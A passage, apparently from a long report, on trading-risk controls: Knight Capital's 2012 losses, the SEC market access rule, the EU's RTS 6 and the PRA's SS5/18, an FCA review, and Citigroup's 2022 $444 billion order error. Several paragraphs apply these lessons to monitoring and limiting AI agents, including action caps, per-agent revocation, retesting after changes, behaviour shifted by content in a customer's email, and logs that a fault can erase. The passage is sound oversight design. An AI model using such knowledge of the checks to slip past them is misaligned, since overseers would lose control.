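Finally, the broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Some firms and trade groups had asked the SEC to let the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm certify instead. The SEC refused because it wanted the most senior manager to be responsible and hoped the duty would get business and compliance staff to talk to each other. A chief executive can also order the business to fix the controls, though a chief risk officer might well understand them better.

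### How Knight reviewed its controls

Knight's compliance department led the first assessment under the rule, working with business and technology staff. They listed Knight's controls, confirmed that the controls worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order.

The list also had gaps. An early version left out a trading group that produced a large share of Knight's orders. Another desk was missing until July 2012, even though it had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Later reviewers had to correct the list before they could evaluate anything. Staff also disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that they existed.

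A supervisory control group carried out the later reviews. A senior manager from the business unit concerned had to approve each piece of its work, and a compliance analyst checked the work twice a year. Parliament's Commission had warned against letting business units assess the performance of the staff who restrain them, and Knight let its units approve the reviews as well. Managers can usefully correct a reviewer's facts, but a reviewer who needs their approval may hesitate to write something they will dislike.

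The SEC's findings contain no evidence that a manager suppressed criticism of the router, and the reviews never considered whether it needed a safeguard against malfunction. Greater independence alone might therefore have changed little, since an outsider with the same checklist would probably have passed the same controls. When the SEC (2013) announced the case, its first under the rule, it quoted Daniel Hawke, the head of its market abuse unit, who wanted brokers to look at every component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

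A risk officer who didn't know that Power Peg existed could still have asked what would stop the router if it sent a million orders that nobody wanted. Knight had no good answer, though a recent loss had given it a reason to look for one. In October 2011 a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system's controls and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

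In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing a drafting error. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error. All of them believed that Knight complied. Better wording would have met a legal requirement, but the certificate would still have been based on the same reviews.

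As part of the settlement, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It could not dismiss the consultant without written approval from SEC staff, or employ the consultant for two years afterwards. If Knight objected to a recommendation and the two could not agree on an alternative, Knight had to follow the recommendation. This gave the consultant more protection and authority than many second-line risk functions have, but only for one full review and a later check on Knight's changes.

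### What an enforced limit would have done

The $2 million limit on the 33 Account makes it possible to estimate what enforcement by software would have been worth. Knight's unwanted positions, long and short, came to $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over the 45 minutes, the rate was

$6.65 billion ÷ 45 ≈ $148 million a minute, or about $2.5 million a second

The account would have reached its limit in about 0.8 seconds. Knight eventually lost about seven cents for every dollar of its positions. At that rate, stopping the router at different times would have had these results:

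| Router stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds, at an enforced $2 million limit | $2 million | About $140,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | About $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | About $51 million |
| 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | About $460 million |

A risk officer who noticed the problem and stopped the router within five minutes would have prevented almost nine-tenths of the loss. The remaining $51 million would still have been more than 350 times the loss under the automatic limit.

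The calculation uses the average rate, although the positions probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, and faster after the attempted fix. If the initial rate was a tenth of the average, the account would have taken about eight seconds to reach the limit, which makes little difference. The loss per dollar would also have been different for a small position, because trading billions of dollars of shares moves their prices.

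The 33 Account recorded trades only after they had happened. A limit on the account could have stopped further orders, but orders already at the exchanges might still have gone through. A limit that counted orders as they left the router, as the rule requires, would have acted sooner.

The biggest simplification is assuming that Knight could have enforced a $2 million limit, which may have been too low. If the account sometimes exceeded that figure on ordinary days, a hard block would have needlessly halted a router that carried about 1% of US share trading, and Knight would soon have raised the limit. But even a hard block at an illustrative $200 million would have stopped the router after about 81 seconds, with a loss of around $14 million, 97% less than the actual loss.

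An independent risk function can choose the figure well, because a risk officer can spend weeks on it and argue with the trading desk before any money is at stake. The SEC's staff treats the figure as a matter of reasonable business judgement, but says a broker should be able to show why it chose that figure and how it meaningfully limits the firm's exposure.

Limits like this also work for AI agents when software can count the harm. A company can cap an agent's payments at $2,000 a day or its emails at 50 an hour, and enforce both caps without knowing why the agent acts as it does. The email cap would limit the damage if an agent tried to send thousands of mistaken emails, but it would not stop a single email that sent one client's records to another client.

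### The rule since 2013

The rule is still in force. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, listed it under its original heading in *Title 17 Commodity and Securities Exchanges* as of 8 July 2026. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) from FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, also includes the rule's main duties.

A later case shows that an automatic block is not enough on its own. On 20 August 2013, about a year after Knight's losses, Goldman Sachs sent around 16,000 options orders to exchanges, mistakenly priced at $1. Goldman had electronic circuit breakers that shut off outgoing messages when they became too frequent, but the SEC found that an employee had lifted several of them. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee worked in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored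 the bank's trading systems. The employee believed they had the authority to lift the breakers, and nobody objected. About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the market opening.

Goldman paid $7 million to settle the case, according to Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs Pays $7 Million SEC Penalty For Erroneous Options Trades* (2015), which attributes the faulty orders to weak controls over new software. The bank's price checks were also much looser before the market opened than during normal hours. The SEC concluded that Goldman would have intercepted thousands of the $1 orders if it had used similar price limits at both times.

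A block that one employee can lift on their own judgement is a soft block, whatever the firm calls it. Soft blocks can be useful, because some unusual orders are genuine, but someone has to check how people use them. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker that agreed to pay an exchange an $85,000 fine, partly for having no system to record and review traders' overrides of soft blocks.

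FINRA has found brokers that set limits that were unreasonable for their business, changed them during the day without approval, or did not make sure that temporary increases expired. Others left some order types out of their price checks or failed to document the annual review. FINRA does not give the number of firms involved, so its list does not show how common these failures are.

A second line could do most of what FINRA describes as good practice without approving individual orders. Traders who release an order stopped by a soft block should record their reasons, and a supervisor should review them separately. Staff should approve and document temporary increases in a limit and check that it returns to its original value. Firms should also test whether hard blocks work. At Knight, testing the 33 Account would have shown that its $2 million limit did not stop any orders.

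## The European rule that makes an independent function watch trading algorithms live

The American market access rule makes brokers set automatic limits on their orders, but it doesn't specify who inside the firm should watch the software as it trades. European law has specified this since January 2018. At investment firms that trade by algorithm, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must watch it as it trades.

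The European Commission set this requirement in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU. *MiFID RTS 6*, a glossary entry from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British financial markets, confirms that the UK version is part of UK law.

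RTS 6 covers all five of the activities open to a second line.

| Activity | What RTS 6 requires | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at a gate (Articles 5 and 11) | Authorisation of each release or substantial update, and review of each material change | People whom senior managers designate |
| Enforced limits (Articles 8 and 15) | Automatic blocks on orders with an unusual price, value or size, and on excessive messages | Software, with the risk function verifying any exception |
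| Live monitoring (Article 16) | Real-time alerts and a prompt response | The trader and an independent risk function |
| Review afterwards (Article 13) | Automated surveillance for market manipulation, with alerts by the next trading day | Monitoring staff, who report suspicious trading to compliance |
| Testing the controls (Articles 9 and 10) | A stress test and a validation report every year | The risk function writes the report and internal audit checks it |

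### Five seconds for the alert, no deadline for the response

Under Article 16, the trader and the risk function must both look for signs of disorderly trading whenever the firm is sending orders. Their software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act as soon as possible, which can mean withdrawing from the market. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people on duty, and the firm must test its contact procedures periodically.

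The five-second limit covers only the first part of detection time. Someone still has to read the alert, recognise the fault and stop the algorithm. The European Commission set no time limit for those steps, and the preamble allows for what is reasonable in terms of efficiency and expense.

At the average rate of Knight Capital's unintended trades in 2012, the firm would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions and lost around $850,000 in the five seconds before an alert. If the person on duty had then taken two minutes to understand the alert and stop the router, the positions would have reached about $308 million and the loss about $21 million. That is far less than the $460 million Knight lost, but about 96% of the $21 million would have built up after the alert.

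Automatic limits therefore have to provide much of the control. Article 15 requires limits that block unusual orders, and a counter on each strategy. Once a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system disables it until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, has since explained in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) how it reads these requirements. ESMA expects firms to add up the small "child" orders that an algorithm sends and compare the total with the original order, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, as happened at Knight. Traders should also be unable to get around a hard block by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. The guidance is non-binding, and ESMA presents it as a way to bring national regulators'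 practices closer together.

Article 15 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This check is close to a credit officer's veto over a loan. It is practical because the order waits while someone reads it, and because exceptions should be few.

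### What the law means by "independent"

Under Article 16, the people watching are independent only if they are not below the trader in the hierarchy and can challenge the trader. They can be the firm's own staff or work for an outside company.

ESMA adds that the people who independently monitor the algorithms should not be directly involved in the trader's activity and need suitable powers, tools and procedures. It says the head of a trading desk would not qualify, because the head is not independent of the desk's traders. An IT department would not qualify either, even if it has no stake in the trades, because ESMA does not consider it equipped to challenge a trader.

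These tests are useful because an inspector can check most of them from an organisation chart and written procedures. But Article 16 does not mention how the firm pays its risk staff or who can dismiss them, both of which the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought mattered.

The definition also allows risk staff to take part in live decisions. A risk officer who watches an algorithm all day, and so shares responsibility for letting it run, still counts as independent, because the law defines independence by who reports to whom. This makes live oversight possible, but it does not make the officer a neutral judge of how well the oversight worked.

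This matters most in the yearly validation, for which Article 9 requires the risk function to write a report on the firm's algorithms, governance and legal compliance. The risk function is then assessing some of its own work, because the report covers the live monitoring, which it may have carried out, and the limits, which ESMA expects it to help set.

The firm's internal audit function, if it has one, must audit the report. Senior managers must approve it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. In a small firm without internal audit, RTS 6 does not require anyone outside management to check how well the risk function monitored the algorithms.

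### The kill switch and the compliance department

Article 12 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty strategy.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades or stop an algorithm from sending new ones. At Knight, orders were turning into trades throughout the 45 minutes, so a switch that only cancelled waiting orders might have helped very little. RTS 6 separately requires arrangements to shut down the algorithm or trading system without disrupting the market.

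Article 2 requires compliance staff either to have access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who has it. A telephone line would be enough, and the article does not require that person to work outside the trading desk. A compliance officer without access may therefore have to persuade someone on the desk to use the switch while losses grow.

To be persuasive, the officer has to understand the problem. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of the firm's algorithms and to stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff responsible for algorithmic trading to have enough knowledge of the strategies, enough skill to follow up on automatic alerts, and enough authority to challenge the people running an algorithm when trading becomes disorderly or looks like market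 abuse. The firm decides what counts as enough, though a regulator can disagree.

A company that uses AI agents could borrow part of this. It could label each action with the agent that took it and the person or team the agent was working for. It could also revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest, and cancel payments that have not yet gone out, but it could not cancel an email that a customer has already read.

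### Testing, release and what the PRA adds

Before releasing an algorithm, a firm must test, in an environment separate from live trading, that it behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must then set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of exchanges it uses. According to the preamble, limits should be cautious and monitoring closer when an algorithm is introduced, so that a fault the tests missed can do less damage.

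Every year, the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This is a sensible test of capacity, but a system with plenty of capacity can still send the wrong orders, as Knight's did.

RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior managers to authorise each release, but that person need not be independent of the trading business. On paper, this approval requirement is therefore weaker than the one for live monitoring.

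The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, asks for more. Its supervisory statement SS5/18, which took effect on 30 June 2018 (PRA, *Algorithmic trading*, 2018), sets out expectations that also cover products outside the scope of RTS 6, such as immediate currency trades. Corporate Law and Governance (2018) reported when the draft statement came out that the PRA had reviewed firms between November 2014 and March 2017 and found shortcomings in how some governed algorithmic trading.

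The PRA (2018) expects every relevant function, including a risk department independent of the traders, to sign off on an algorithm's risks before the firm approves it. These functions should consider both normal conditions and severe but plausible ones. The PRA also expects different people to write and test the code, and risk staff to have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading as well as question it.

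The PRA defines the kill switch more broadly than Article 12 does. The switch should stop trading or cut off a user's access, and trading should restart only when a person intervenes. The firm should test how quickly the switch works and decide in advance who may restart trading.

Even when the lines are separate, the risk department may own a limit that sits inside the traders' software, where risk staff cannot change it themselves. In SS5/18, the PRA expects firms to have a written policy on how such limits are changed and who changes them on the risk department's instruction. It also expects a single inventory of all controls, showing whether each one blocks trading or only sends an alert, who can change its setting, and how far they can change it without permission. Knight would have had to record that its $2 million account limit neither blocked trading nor sent an alert.

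Finally, the risk department should assess what would happen if an algorithm or one of its controls malfunctioned, including a case where trading continues out of control. Knight's reviewers had never considered this.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covers ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The sample included large, medium and small firms. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting evidence to see whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6. They then requested data and looked more closely at particular areas, partly through meetings with the firms.

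An earlier FCA review in February 2018 found that firms were taking steps to reduce the risks but needed to get better at documenting development and testing, considering misconduct, and identifying which of their trading was algorithmic. By 2025 the self-assessments were better and most firms understood the requirements, but some self-assessments still left out whole topics, including the training of compliance staff.

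All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls. A limit without an owner may work well for years, but nobody is responsible for noticing when it no longer suits the business.

Compliance departments varied more. At some firms, compliance staff had weaker technical knowledge, which limited their ability to challenge how the algorithms traded. Some played little part in important processes or poorly understood the pre-trade and post-trade controls. A few hours of training might satisfy a loose reading of "general understanding" but leave an officer unable to judge a developer's answer.

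At the better firms, informed compliance staff talked to developers before an algorithm's release, often questioning them hard about what it did and how it would behave in the market. This is the form of challenge that depends least on speed, because the algorithm is not yet trading and the officer has time to think about an answer before asking another question.

Firms also released algorithms cautiously, sending small pilot trades to the live market and examining the results closely before going further. Many put an algorithm through a full review when moving it to a new market, even if it had run elsewhere for years. Some tested algorithms against episodes of real market stress and quickly added new episodes as they occurred. Others used unsophisticated simulations, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's tests.

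Some firms considered misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance after trading than in testing, so they were more likely to discover that an algorithm could manipulate a market only after it had traded there. At some firms, a few people had to handle a large volume of surveillance alerts. Investigations often took longer where procedures were informal. Other firms reopened a random sample of closed alerts, which is a useful way to test the judgement of the people who closed them.

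All ten firms passed on pre-trade controls, which is encouraging, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all such firms had inadequate controls, a random sample of ten would still contain no failures about 6% of the time. The FCA does not describe its sample as random. It also started from documents the firms had written about themselves, and does not report testing the controls by sending forbidden orders.

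The larger gap concerns live monitoring by risk staff, the most distinctive requirement in RTS 6. The review has separate findings on governance, testing, pre-trade and post-trade controls, and surveillance, but none on whether risk staff watched the algorithms effectively or ever stopped one. It also examined trading firms' compliance with RTS 6, so it does not show how well banks follow the PRA's stricter statement.

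The FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they will fix problems, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). By September 2025, it had made no further data requests.

ESMA found broadly similar results in the EU. In 2024, it and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets that began with a trading error at Citigroup. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but they set and governed them in different ways, not always robustly.

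### When a change needs approval, and algorithms that learn

RTS 6 requires a review before any material change to live trading systems, and a record of what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. But it does not define "material", and a developer in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor, so an important change could skip the review.

ESMA's 2026 briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Examples include new decision rules, a different way of splitting orders, a move into another market, a replacement data feed, a change to a limit or to the kill switch, and the retraining of a machine learning component. By this standard, Knight clearly made a material change when it moved the router's share counter in 2005, and it should have retested the old code.

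Firms still have to apply the definition honestly. The PRA warns them against splitting a significant change into smaller ones to get each a lighter review. Some of the firms that the FCA visited in 2025 required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not. That removes the incentive to mislabel changes, although a manager with dozens to approve may stop reading them. Other firms looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. This seems a better use of a second line, which can sample the log of minor changes without delaying them.

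Algorithms that learn make the problem harder, because many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm's model recalibrates itself every night, its typical order grows by 0.5% each time, and the firm treats any change above 5% as material. If the firm compares each version with the previous night's, it will never require a new test, even though the typical order will be about three and a half times as large after 250 trading days. If it compares each version with the last one it tested, the change will pass 5% on the tenth night. ESMA warns about this accumulation but does not prescribe a way to measure it.

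Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA applies their existing articles to it. It expects regulators to check that firms consider AI in their yearly self-assessments. It also wants firms to allow for the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set automatic limits, because conventional software often turns those signals into orders with no person involved. The EU's AI Act adds little for now, since it does not class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

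ESMA's boldest conclusion is that trading algorithms should be explainable. It infers this from Article 2, which requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of them. That is a lot to infer from a modest phrase, because a compliance officer can understand what a neural network is for, what data it uses and what limits apply to it without being able to explain why it bought a particular share at 10.03. If ESMA wants explanations of individual trades, some current models probably cannot provide them. A general understanding is achievable, and is enough to set limits and recognise some faults, but it gives the officer little basis for disputing an individual trade.

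In October 2026 Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said that the pace of AI development had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services.

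Much of ESMA's list of material changes would suit such agents. A new version of the supplier's underlying model resembles a change of third-party provider, rewritten instructions resemble new decision rules, and access to another tool or group of customers widens the agent's scope. A company could require a new test for each of these changes. But an agent may start behaving differently because of something in a customer's email, with no change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Nothing would then trigger a new test, so the company has to rely on its limits and on whoever is watching the agent.

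## Citigroup, 2022: a trading error that live monitoring did not stop

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but told the bank's software to sell $444 billion. RTS 6 had applied for more than four years, and the firm had hard blocks, soft blocks and two teams responsible for watching orders live. The software still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

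Both of the firm's British regulators investigated and fined it, the FCA £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order minute by minute, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier warnings. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of Tom Ogg, who advised the PRA.

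### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked the firm to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a global share index. The trader worked on the Delta One desk, whose products closely track the price of shares or indices. To offset the European part of the firm's risk, the trader planned to sell a basket of the shares in a European index.

A spreadsheet tool that could work out the contents of the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system, PTE. The system had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to

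58 million × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

Both regulators give the figure as $444 billion.

The trader, whom the Bank of England describes as experienced, checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

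### What the blocks stopped

PTE then opened a single window containing 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which leaves 646 soft warnings. The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list.

One of the soft blocks was designed for this kind of mistake. It warned traders when a basket's total value exceeded $100 million. But it could not calculate the total without the missing market data, so it showed only a message, at the bottom of the list, that the total could not be found. PTE evidently could add up the orders another way, because the next window showed a total of about $196 billion, which the trader confirmed by clicking "OK".

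The regulators differ on how much then reached the trading algorithm. The PRA says that CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, generated orders worth $196 billion. The FCA's breakdown also has $196 billion leaving PTE, but deducts seven orders that CitiSmart did not accept because of missing data and closed markets:

| Stage, according to the FCA | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
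| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by CitiSmart | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks removed more than half the basket's value without anyone having to read a warning. But they applied to each stock separately, and the limit was $2 billion per stock, about 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader had meant to sell. London had no hard block on a basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022.

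The firm also had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but the block did not cover orders sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA concluded that either of these blocks would have stopped every order in the basket.

The algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. In about 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had accepted. This was still enough to disturb the market. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. The falls were larger in the Nordic countries, at about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, according to the exchange decision in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Citigroup lost $48 million.

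One of CitiSmart's controls suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when the desk that handled clients' electronic orders raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for two years, and on 2 May the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA believes the old threshold would have significantly reduced the sales.

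Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* concludes that the first line should not relax limits without the second line's authorisation. That is sensible, but a risk officer asked in March 2020 would probably have agreed to the increase. An expiry date on the increase would have been more useful, because someone would have had to justify 15% again once markets had calmed down.

### Who was watching

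The PRA sometimes calls the firm's live monitoring teams "risk functions", which could give the impression that they belonged to the second line. In fact they belonged to the first:

| Team | Line | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Delta One desk | First | Entered the order and later cancelled it |
| Algorithmic Service Desk | First | Normally watched orders from the bank's own desks, but was on leave that day |
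| Electronic Execution desk | First | Normally watched clients' orders, and was covering for the service desk |
| E-Trading Risk and Controls | First | Watched all types of trading for signs of a disorderly market |
| Electronic Trading Risk Management | Second | Oversaw electronic trading and reviewed its limits |
| Independent Compliance Risk Management | Second | Reviewed trading desks' controls and conduct |
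| Internal audit | Third | Audited the other two lines |

Citigroup set up E-Trading Risk and Controls in 2018 to meet the requirement for independent live monitoring. RTS 6's chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* allows a first-line team to do this monitoring if it is independent of the trader. Neither regulator describes a second-line team watching the orders that morning. The case therefore tests independent monitoring within the first line, though a second-line team with the same screens might have done no better.

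Within six seconds, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. They appeared on the Algorithmic Service Desk's monitoring screen. A member of the Electronic Execution desk, which did not usually monitor suspended orders from the bank's own traders, had taken over the screen at 8.48, eight minutes before the order.

When European markets fell and clients asked the Electronic Execution desk what was happening, its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause. The alerts on the monitoring screen linked the orders to a single desk and trader, but nobody escalated them. The Electronic Execution desk did not learn that Citigroup was responsible until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA also found that the Algorithmic Service Desk was understaffed, with a vacancy that had been open for a year.

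E-Trading Risk and Controls used a different screen, fed by a system called HALO that passed on only some alerts. According to the PRA, HALO filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that CitiSmart had suspended for sending too many messages, leaving the team with eight. Those eight could still have been enough to prompt a phone call, but the team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

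The trader found the mistake after opening a risk system at 9.07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected to see a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million, growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket and succeeded at 9.10 and 30 seconds.

If the algorithm sold at a steady pace, it sold about $100 million a minute. This gives a rough idea of what different responses would have achieved:

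| First effective warning | Time until cancellation | Shares sold |
|---|---|---|
| A call to the trader two minutes after the alerts, then 3.5 minutes to cancel | 5.5 minutes | About $560 million |
| The trader's own discovery, as happened | About 14 minutes | $1.4 billion |
| The email at 9.31, if someone had cancelled at once | About 34 minutes | About $3.5 billion |

The real pace of selling probably varied as CitiSmart suspended more orders. But the calculation suggests that a prompt call would have prevented about 60% of the sales, while a hard block on the whole basket would have prevented all of them.

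Staff at Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges also had trouble reaching the bank. They tried to call the person registered as Citigroup's head of trading, who no longer held the job, and needed several more calls to find someone who could explain the sales. They got the explanation more than an hour after the order, and only because they had asked for it. Nasdaq Helsinki fined Citigroup's German affiliate €350,000, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, fined it a further €12.975 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, BaFin, 2024). The affiliate had outsourced its monitoring of algorithmic trading to the London firm, but BaFin held that the affiliate was still responsible for the design of its own trading system.

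### Four years of findings

The Electronic Execution desk had missed an important alert before. In May 2018 a client wanted to move its shares from another bank to Citigroup, which meant placing matching buy and sell orders at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The desk noticed the purchase had been rejected and resubmitted part of it, but did not notice the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. Citigroup's purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

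At that time the desk's monitoring screen did not rank alerts by value or show that two orders were related. The bank's own review recommended ranking the alerts. By 2022 the screen connected each alert to a desk and trader, but this only helped if someone acted on the alert.

The clearest warning about soft blocks came in 2020. In August, internal audit reported that managers were not checking whether traders' overrides in PTE and another order system were appropriate, and that erroneous orders could therefore disrupt the market. In October, the second line's compliance reviewers reported that managers were not monitoring overrides in Cash Equities. The audit had covered other desks that used PTE, so neither report was specifically about Delta One.

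In November 2020 a Delta One trader closed a PTE warning window and sent an order with the wrong price limits, which a software update had applied by mistake. The loss was minor. The trader said the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Linklaters suggests that traders may have learned to dismiss the window because of its design, which let them clear every soft warning with one click. A record of overrides would have let a reviewer test this by showing how often traders dismissed the window and how many of those orders were wrong.

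Traders could also change some of the limits that were meant to restrain them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes, or about three per trading day, to the maximum trade value in CitiQuote, a system that gives clients automatic price quotes. Each change needed approval from a risk and compliance council, but the traders did not know this and never asked for approval. Only 31 raised the limit, so most were probably harmless.

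Internal audit found four of the 19 Delta One controls it tested in 2018 ineffective, and 12 of the 31 it tested in 2020. The audits tested different sets of controls, so these results do not prove that the desk was getting worse. Only three of the controls tested in each year were automated.

The second line also had weaknesses. Electronic Trading Risk Management found that the first line had left some trading applications out of its inventory and managed some limits badly, but in September 2021 internal audit rated the second line's own governance of electronic trading "Considerable Improvements Needed". The responsible governance body did not consistently review alerts about breaches of mandatory limits. The bank had no central record of certain market-risk breaches, and second-line risk functions did not report indicators specific to electronic trading.

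Electronic Trading Risk Management was also supposed to challenge the business's annual review of its mandatory limits. An external review in 2022 found that records of this challenge did not always exist for the previous year. The list of mandatory limits left out PTE's controls on price and trading volume, so a risk officer working from that list would have had no reason to ask why those controls did not block more orders.

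The PRA expects risk staff to have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading. Its account of Citigroup describes many reports, ratings and action plans, but no occasion when the second line imposed a limit or restricted a desk. It is not clear whether second-line staff lacked this authority or had it and did not use it. In either case, they could report a weakness and then have to wait for the business to fix it.

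Authority might not have been enough, though. The PRA has much more power over a bank than the bank's own risk officers do. It told Citigroup in 2019, 2020 and 2021 that its controls fell short, and in November 2021 it ordered an outside review of the technology behind the firm's high-frequency trading.

Citigroup identified 59 repairs in its March 2021 self-assessment and, according to the PRA, fixed a significant majority of the problems found by internal audit and compliance before the end of May 2022. But none of the internal reports that the PRA describes mentions that London lacked New York's basket-level block. This omission may have been part of the problem, because the bank could have completed a long list of repairs and still not installed the control that mattered most on 2 May. The PRA expects firms to consider whether a repair in one area is also needed elsewhere in the group,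 and a reviewer who compared the two desks' settings would have found the gap.

### A fault that disabled its own alarm

A year before the $444 billion order, Citigroup had an incident that better staffing of the monitoring screens would not have prevented. In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to turn off some checks in XSOR, the software that passes CitiSmart's orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart already performed them. Because of a bug, this also turned off XSOR's control against duplicate orders and its checks on price and volume, and nobody noticed for four months.

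In May 2021 XSOR began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. The teams monitoring the algorithm received no alerts because the control that would have triggered them had been disabled. The exchange noticed the problem at 2.27 p.m. Citigroup's technology staff got approval from the Electronic Execution desk and cancelled the client's order by 2.45, after XSOR had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, this would have taken about half an hour, and XSOR would have generated about 650,000 of the orders after the exchange noticed.

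The people watching could not tell a disabled control from a quiet day. More staff or a faster response would not have helped, because detection depended on a part of the system that had failed. If the firm had regularly sent a deliberate duplicate through a test version of XSOR with the same settings, the control's failure to block it would probably have revealed the bug long before May.

The firm could also have monitored a source that did not depend on XSOR's controls, such as the exchange's count of the orders it received. A sudden rise to 600 orders a second would have stood out even if every alarm inside XSOR had been off. In October 2020 the second line's compliance reviewers had criticised the lack of a similar check at Delta One, a real-time comparison of the bank's records of completed electronic trades with the exchanges' records. That check might not have caught the XSOR fault,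 since it would have covered only completed trades, and on a different desk.

PTE had a related weakness on 2 May 2022. Missing market data affected both the field where the trader checked the total and the soft block on large baskets, so two apparently separate checks failed together. A safer design would have stopped the basket until someone could calculate the missing total. This would sometimes delay legitimate trades, which is presumably why designers often let an order continue when a check cannot run.

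The same problem can arise with AI agents. If a company monitors an agent only through a log that the agent's own software produces, a fault in that software can both cause harmful actions and remove the record of them. The company can compare the log with records kept elsewhere, such as the bank's list of payments or the mail server's count of messages. A mismatch would show that the log was incomplete, though not why.

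### What Citigroup changed

Citigroup made the most important changes within 11 days of the incident. The FCA gives these dates and figures:

| Control | On 2 May 2022 | After the change |
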